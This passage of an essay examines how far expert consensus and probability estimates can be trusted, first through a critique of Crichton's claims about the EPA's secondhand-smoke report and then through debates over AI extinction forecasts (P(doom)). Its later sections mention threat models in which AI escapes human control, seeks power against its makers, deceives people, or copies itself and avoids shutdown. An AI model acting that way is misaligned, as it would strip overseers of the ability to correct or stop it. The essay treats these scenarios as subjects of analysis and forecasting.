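Agreement is good evidence when the people who agree could easily have disagreed. In the early 1900s the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Several other French physicists reported seeing it too, but physicists elsewhere could not. In 1904 an American visitor, Robert Wood, secretly removed a supposedly essential part of Blondlot's apparatus, and Blondlot still reported seeing the rays. His colleagues had probably deferred to his reputation, so their reports added little evidence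 beyond his own.

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a little dissent can make a consensus more convincing. He imagines a layperson who wants to know whether a theory is true and has only the opinions of 100 experts to go on. She already knows that at least 51 accept it. If the other 49 judge independently, and each has a 90% chance of accepting a true theory, about 44 should accept it if it is true, for a total of 95. The chance that all 49 would accept a true theory is only about 0.6%.

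She also allows a 1% chance of groupthink, where nearly everyone else copies the majority. Copying tends to produce complete agreement, so if all 100 experts agree, she has to take groupthink seriously, and copied opinions give her no new evidence. With Dellsén's numbers, the theory is best supported when 95 experts accept it, and complete agreement supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

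Dellsén made up these figures to illustrate the idea, and he exempts matters so well established that experts could hardly be wrong, such as the cause of tuberculosis. His argument also works only if the dissenters are sincere, because dissent that a company pays for is no sign that the other experts thought for themselves.

Experts can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same data, or because their careers depend on the same people. *The paradox of the climate change consensus* (2016), on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, argues that climate scientists who support the consensus find it easier to publish, get funding and win awards. Such rewards probably discourage some dissent, but they can't explain why the Earth's later warming roughly matched most of the old projections. An essay in *Skeptic* gives a clearer example of herding. Its author questioned an accepted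 view about political behavior, and most critics appealed to authority instead of offering evidence.

### The EPA's estimate

Research on secondhand smoke and lung cancer began much as Crichton thought science should. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that nonsmoking Japanese women had a higher risk of lung cancer if their husbands smoked. The tobacco industry attacked his study, but other researchers later found the same pattern. Ong and Glantz reviewed the study as a classic of public health in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*.

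When the EPA issued its report in January 1993, it had 30 such studies from eight countries. Crichton mentioned only the eleven American ones. Together, the American studies gave a relative risk of 1.19, meaning the wives of smokers were 19% more likely to get lung cancer than the wives of nonsmokers. The 90% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.04 to 1.35.

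According to Crichton, the EPA found no statistical association at the usual 95% level, so it lowered the level to 90%. But the EPA's figures for the American studies imply a 95% interval of about 1.02 to 1.39. That interval stays just above 1.0, so the studies would have passed the usual test for a real difference in risk. The switch to 90% narrowed the interval and made the result look firmer, but the association didn't depend on it.

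The EPA defended its use of a 90% confidence interval in *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), the pamphlet that Crichton cited. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Because smoking was already known to cause lung cancer, the EPA tested only whether secondhand smoke raised the risk and put the whole 5% at the lower end, which is the same as using the bottom of a 90% interval.

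The reasoning is defensible, but the timing was bad. Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* (2012) recounts that the EPA's 1990 draft used 95% intervals. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist who advised the agency, warned that changing them afterwards would look like an attempt to influence the result. He was right, and the EPA should have chosen the confidence level before it saw the data. Crichton himself relied on consensus here, since the 95% level is only a convention that scientists in many fields have agreed to use.

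The case against secondhand smoke also relied on more than the American average. The EPA reported that 24 of the 30 studies found a higher risk among smokers' wives. All 17 studies that separated women by exposure found a higher risk in the most exposed group. Risk rose with exposure in all 14 studies that looked for a trend, and the trend was statistically significant in ten. The EPA put the odds of getting that many significant trends by chance at less than one in a billion. This doesn't rule out a mistake common to many of the studies, such as counting smokers as women who had never smoked because they said so.

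Three physicians, Huber, Brockie and Mahajan, objected that the EPA had ignored the usual criteria for telling cause from coincidence. A reply published by the Cato Institute pointed out that the physicians had left out a separate line of evidence. Nonsmokers take in enough nicotine from other people's smoke that, judging by lung cancer in smokers, one would expect some extra lung cancer in nonsmokers too.

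Crichton said that a relative risk below 3 was too small for the EPA to act on or for the *New England Journal of Medicine* to publish. This seems to exaggerate a remark by Marcia Angell, one of the journal's editors, who told *Science* in 1995 that the journal generally looked for a relative risk of 3 or more, especially for new or biologically implausible findings. The finding that secondhand smoke is harmful was neither new nor implausible. Small relative risks deserve more suspicion because a modest bias can produce them, but they can still mean many deaths when exposure is common.

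The figure of 3,000 deaths a year was the weaker part of the EPA's work. The EPA attributed only 800 of those deaths to smoke at home, which is what most of the studies had measured. It attributed the other 2,200 to smoke at work and in social settings. The total depended heavily on assumptions about how much smoke people breathed there, so a range would have been more honest than a single number.

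### The court rulings

Tobacco companies sued the EPA, and on 17 July 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, ruled largely in their favor. He found the agency had broken the law by keeping the industry off an advisory committee. According to Environment News' *Federal Court Rejects EPA Secondhand Smoke Study* (1998), he also wrote that it had "adjusted established procedure and established scientific norms" to support a conclusion it had already announced. Crichton quoted the ruling as proof of misconduct.

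Crichton quoted Osteen's judgment without saying that an appeals court had thrown it out five weeks before the lecture. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation*, decided on 11 December 2002, the Fourth Circuit held that Osteen should never have heard the case, because the EPA's report had no legal force. The judges did not rule on the science, so the reversal did not vindicate the EPA's statistics. They also remarked that the agency had never explained why it left the industry out.

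In 2006 another federal judge, Gladys Kessler, accepted the EPA's explanation of its one-sided test. Schachtman Law says she was misled because the test is equivalent to using the 90% confidence interval. The two are equivalent, but that is no reason to reject the test. Neither judge could settle whether secondhand smoke causes cancer, and Crichton, of all people, should not have treated a court's opinion as scientific evidence.

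### The study that found "no association"

Crichton said a large World Health Organization (WHO) study in 1998 found no association between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. Merletti and colleagues compared 650 lung cancer patients in seven European countries with 1,542 people without the disease (*Multicenter case-control study of exposure to environmental tobacco smoke and lung cancer*, 1998).

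| Exposure | Relative risk (estimate) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke from a spouse | 1.16 | 0.93 to 1.44 |
| Smoke at work | 1.17 | 0.94 to 1.45 |
| Smoke in childhood | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.96 |

The intervals for spouses and work include 1.0, so neither result was statistically significant. The results were consistent with no added risk, but also with a 40% increase, and the estimate for spouses was almost the same as the EPA's. If the true increase was 19%, a study this size would have failed to reach statistical significance about two times in three. Combining its result for spouses with the EPA's American figure gives a relative risk of about 1.18, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.04 to 1.34, so the study Crichton cited against the EPA slightly strengthened the agency's case.

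Of the three results, only the one for childhood exposure was statistically significant. If significance were the only test, we would have to conclude that tobacco smoke protects children from lung cancer. Merletti and colleagues sensibly reported no association with childhood exposure. Still, critics could fairly ask whether anyone would have explained away a significant result in the other direction so readily.

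Newspapers reported "no association" before the study came out. According to The Independent's *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study*, British American Tobacco leaked a version of the findings that left out the 16% increase. The press then accused the WHO of suppressing the study, but Gray (1998) explained in *Secondhand-smoke story goes up in flames* that a journal was still reviewing it. The WHO answered with a press release headed "Passive Smoking Does Cause Lung Cancer." The columnist Jacob Sullum complained in *A whiff of risk* that both sides had gone beyond the evidence. Both had gone beyond what this one study showed, but the WHO could also point to a 1997 analysis of nearly 40 studies, which had found a 24% increase (95% interval: 13% to 36%).

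### What later research found

Crichton also said that well-controlled later studies had found no association. But in June 2002, seven months before he spoke, experts convened by the WHO's cancer agency reviewed the research and classed secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans. In a 2006 report, introduced in *Executive Summary 2nd Hand Smoke SG Report 2006*, the US Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer and that living with a smoker raises the risk by 20% to 30%.

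The strongest contrary result came four months after the lecture. In a study partly funded by the tobacco industry, James Enstrom and the EPA critic Geoffrey Kabat followed a large group of Californians and found a relative risk of 0.99 for women married to smokers. But the 95% interval ran from 0.72 to 1.37, so the result did not rule out the EPA's estimate either.

More recent work supports the view that the effect is real. *Indoor Air Pollution and Lung Cancer Risk* (2026) pooled ten studies that asked patients about their past exposure and found nearly double the odds of lung cancer, though the results varied widely. People who are already ill may remember exposure differently, so the four studies that followed people over time are a better guide. Together they found a 44% increase, with a 95% interval of 19% to 74%. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review in Environmental Tobacco Smoke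 Risk* (2018) found that risk rose with the amount of exposure in four of five studies of this kind.

Crichton had a better case against some other claims about secondhand smoke. He mocked the idea that it causes breast cancer. The Independent's *Greater risks from passive smoking* reported that the cancer agency's 2002 review had found little or no evidence that even smoking did so. In 2006 the Surgeon General still called the evidence on secondhand smoke and breast cancer suggestive but not sufficient. But Crichton was wrong to say there was no evidence for the American Cancer Society's figure of 53,000 deaths a year. That estimate came from a 1991 review, and most of the deaths were from heart disease, which the EPA's report had not covered.

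## The same arguments in disputes over AI-risk forecasts

Crichton's lecture seems to have played almost no part in the debate about artificial intelligence. No prominent text on AI risk appears to quote it, and the critics who make similar objections don't mention him. They probably reached the same arguments because they faced the same kind of problem. Some researchers fear that AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everyone, which they call an existential risk. Nobody has observed such an event, so people offer personal estimates of its probability, called P(doom). These estimates run from 0 to nearly 100%, and people cite them in arguments about laws and research budgets.

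### Multiplying guesses about AI

Rohit Krishnan deliberately adapted the Drake equation to AI in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, multiplying nine probabilities. For "scary AI" to arrive, a system must be truly intelligent, have its own goals, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, have no rivals of its kind, have an alien morality, improve itself, deceive people and develop fast. Krishnan treated the nine as independent and got a result well below most other estimates.

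The result depends heavily on the number of factors. Someone who gives each of the nine a 50% chance gets 0.2%. If the same person grouped these worries into three factors, each with a 50% chance, the result would be 12.5%. A disaster also probably doesn't require all nine, since an AI that developed slowly or had rivals could still be dangerous. Krishnan didn't put much weight on his own figure. He had started out thinking that safety concerns were silly, and he wrote that just listing the variables had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to them.

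Joe Carlsmith made a more careful calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first made public in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He split the argument for the danger into six premises about the world up to 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
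| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a version that won't seek power against its makers' wishes is much harder than building one that will but still looks worth using | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

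Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so Carlsmith did not need to treat them as independent. Their product is about 5%. Lowering each probability by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising each by ten, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. Carlsmith tried wider changes and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

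All this is guesswork, as Crichton would have recognized. But his conclusion that such an expression "means nothing" fits Carlsmith's calculation even less well than it fits Drake's. Published estimates of the number of civilizations in the galaxy differ by a factor of more than 100 billion, while changing the probability of every one of Carlsmith's premises by ten percentage points changes the answer by a factor of eight. To get a tiny risk, a skeptic has to argue that at least one premise is very unlikely, and others can then examine that argument.

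Evidence can also change the inputs. In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents or let them run without a human in the loop. Both have happened. A reader who now considers Carlsmith's first two premises settled and keeps his other numbers gets about 10%.

Carlsmith's method has a problem that Drake's does not, because the danger from AI depends partly on how people respond to warnings, while the rate of star formation doesn't depend on human opinion. A forecaster who puts the risk at 5% may already be assuming that governments will act, but someone else may cite that figure as a reason for governments not to act.

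A health economist applied the method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used on the Drake equation, replacing single guesses with ranges. He asked 42 people, mostly readers of websites where AI risk is a common topic, to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps. Then, 5,000 times, he picked a random person's answer for each step and multiplied the answers together. The typical result was 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk is probably below 3%.

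Readers objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose one person gives 10% at each of six steps and another gives 99% at each. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Shuffling their answers treats a person's estimate for one step as unrelated to their estimate for the next, and lowers the average to about 3%. The economist replied that his respondents' answers were not correlated enough to matter much. When he multiplied each person's own answers, the typical result rose only to 2.3%.

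The more serious objection is that his 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives low estimates a lot of influence. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Catastrophe would then happen about a quarter of the time, but the geometric mean gives only 9%. For the Drake equation, the ordinary mean was misleading because it gave the average number of civilizations, while the question was whether there were any. An AI catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so if we accept the 5,000 results as a fair picture of our uncertainty, their ordinary mean is the probability we want. The method that made it unsurprising that we see no other civilizations therefore gives much less reason to think AI is safe.

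### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The fullest criticism of these estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Car insurers can point to past accidents, but nothing in the past closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. Without past cases, a forecaster might rely on a well-tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much the dust would darken the sky, using models similar to the nuclear winter models that Crichton dismissed. But nobody has a comparable theory of how companies and governments will handle a machine smarter than they are.

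This leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more.

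Narayanan and Kapoor show why it is hard to settle this by trusting whoever has the best record when the events are rare. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet by their calculation, it could take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. They assume that the two forecast different events, which makes the difference in scores depend much more on luck. If both answered the same questions, something like 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone makes.

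Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

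This is a better argument than Crichton's. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call the numbers meaningless and accept that better evidence could one day make them useful. They object to governments imposing burdensome rules, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to use and modify, because of a figure nobody can justify. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. But they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They promised to make the case in a later essay, but that case requires the same kind of judgment about an unprecedented future that they criticize in others.

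Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* comes closest to Crichton's wording. It argues that a P(doom) "can't be wrong about the world" and therefore gives no information about it. If someone says 30% and AI turns out fine, that outcome is consistent with the forecast. This is true of any single forecast, including a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. We trust the rain forecast because the same forecaster has made thousands of others, and we can check how often it rained. We can't check extinction forecasts this way. More usefully, the essay suggests working on smaller claims that experiments can refute, such as whether a certain way of training an AI makes it deceive people. Crichton asked for much the same when he said that science needs results that others can reproduce.

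### Ignorance is not safety

Even if all these numbers are unreliable, the risk could still be high. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in 2023 in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, but that would not be a reason to relax.

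History doesn't provide an obvious starting point either. Alexander notes that a hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. His own estimate was 33%, and he didn't derive it from anything either. He also wrote that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That rule soon fails, because someone equally ignorant about extinction, utopia and everything in between can't give each of them 50%.

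The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doesn't expect extinction any time soon, but in *p(doom)* he still rejects the argument that we needn't worry about a risk we can't estimate. He points out that nobody can say how likely engineered organisms are to kill us all, and we take precautions anyway. He quotes Aryeh Englander, a graduate student working on such estimates, who says that P(doom) matters only as it relates to specific decisions. If a government would take the same precautions at 10% as at 90%, it doesn't need a more exact figure. This only partly answers the complaint about false precision, because many forecasters put the risk far below 10%.

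In *Big bang, low bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price proposes that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence we should need before we take a risk seriously. The principle is sensible, but it needs a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, even a minuscule probability of it outweighs everything else, and any frightening story could justify spending the whole budget. Halting an industry should require better evidence than studying a risk, because it costs much more.

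Cotra thinks AI poses a serious existential risk, but she has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her concern do. She compares science to a court, which throws out some good evidence because looser rules would let in too much bad evidence. She expects that if governments acted more readily on speculation, we would get vaccine bans sooner than thoughtful AI regulation. But she thinks science's caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed," because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In a 2025 randomized trial by the testing organization METR, AI tools from early that year seemed to slow programmers down. When her colleagues tried to test later tools, the experiment broke down because programmers were so reluctant to work without AI that some dropped out.

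Cotra hopes that researchers can still reach a consensus solid enough to support technical standards. She would base it on experiments, shared experience and a record of whose predictions came true. Crichton never considered this kind of consensus, because he treated agreement as something people invoke when they have no evidence.

### Experts who disagree

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement cited no evidence and gave no probability, so its persuasive force came from its signatories, who included many leading AI scientists. Paul Ehrlich had also defended nuclear winter by appealing to the scientists who supported it, and Crichton's objection applies here too. In *Existential Risk?*, an open letter to his readers, Andrew Ng disagreed with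 the statement but expressed great respect for scientists who had signed it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* said that even the possibility of superintelligence was "far from a consensus view" among AI researchers.

The signatures show that the worry is not confined to cranks. But some writers on AI safety go further and claim a scientific consensus, by which they mean agreement within the AI safety community. People usually join that community because they are already worried, so their agreement is poor evidence for anyone outside it. Carlsmith said that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, and that he expected this to distort his judgment in ways he couldn't fully correct.

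*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested whether the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't listened to each other. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to read, debate and make forecasts for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project.

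| Median forecast | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the debate | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI beats humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent animals. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might bring the groups together. One of the best was whether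 testers would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so the study doesn't measure how common each view is. Open Philanthropy funded it, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. Crichton wanted his blindly funded institute to prevent this sort of arrangement, though the funder's involvement didn't produce a convenient agreement here. An outsider has no single expert view on AI extinction to defer to, and Crichton's suspicion of appeals to consensus is much more justified here than it was for climate change or secondhand smoke.

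In September 2026 the argument over P(doom) reached a far larger audience. The researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic in a post on X and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him in another post and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

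Axios set his figure beside others, including 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These figures don't all measure the same thing, since Hinton was talking about extinction and Amodei meant the chance that things go "really, really badly." Axios also explained that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but the public heard it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that a plane will crash. Crichton's complaint about guesses that sound like measurements is fair here, even though nobody tried to hide that they were guessing.

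### How AI forecasts have fared

Crichton liked to cite failed predictions as evidence, and critics of AI warnings do the same. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists the population bomb, peak oil and the energy crisis among catastrophes that never occurred, though the energy crisis arguably did occur, since drivers in the 1970s had to line up for gasoline. Such a list is a good reason to distrust people who confidently predict catastrophe, but it is weak evidence about extinction in particular. Any past prediction of human extinction must have failed for people to be alive to list it.

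Shorter-term forecasts can be checked. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had been settled. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Across three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the progress that took place an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of this at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

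The same people were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports Crichton's doubts about predicting society a century ahead, since these forecasters went badly wrong within three years.

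But their mistakes about AI don't support Crichton's conclusion that such futures aren't worth thinking about. Forecasters who had relied on AI remaining weak would have been unprepared. His comparison with a New Yorker in 1900 worrying about horse manure is weaker against a warning like Hubinger's, which covers the next ten years and a technology already in use.

The results also don't show whether the AI experts or the superforecasters are right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised readers to trust the superforecasters over the experts, if they trusted anyone, but the experts came closer on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who had been more accurate on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks.
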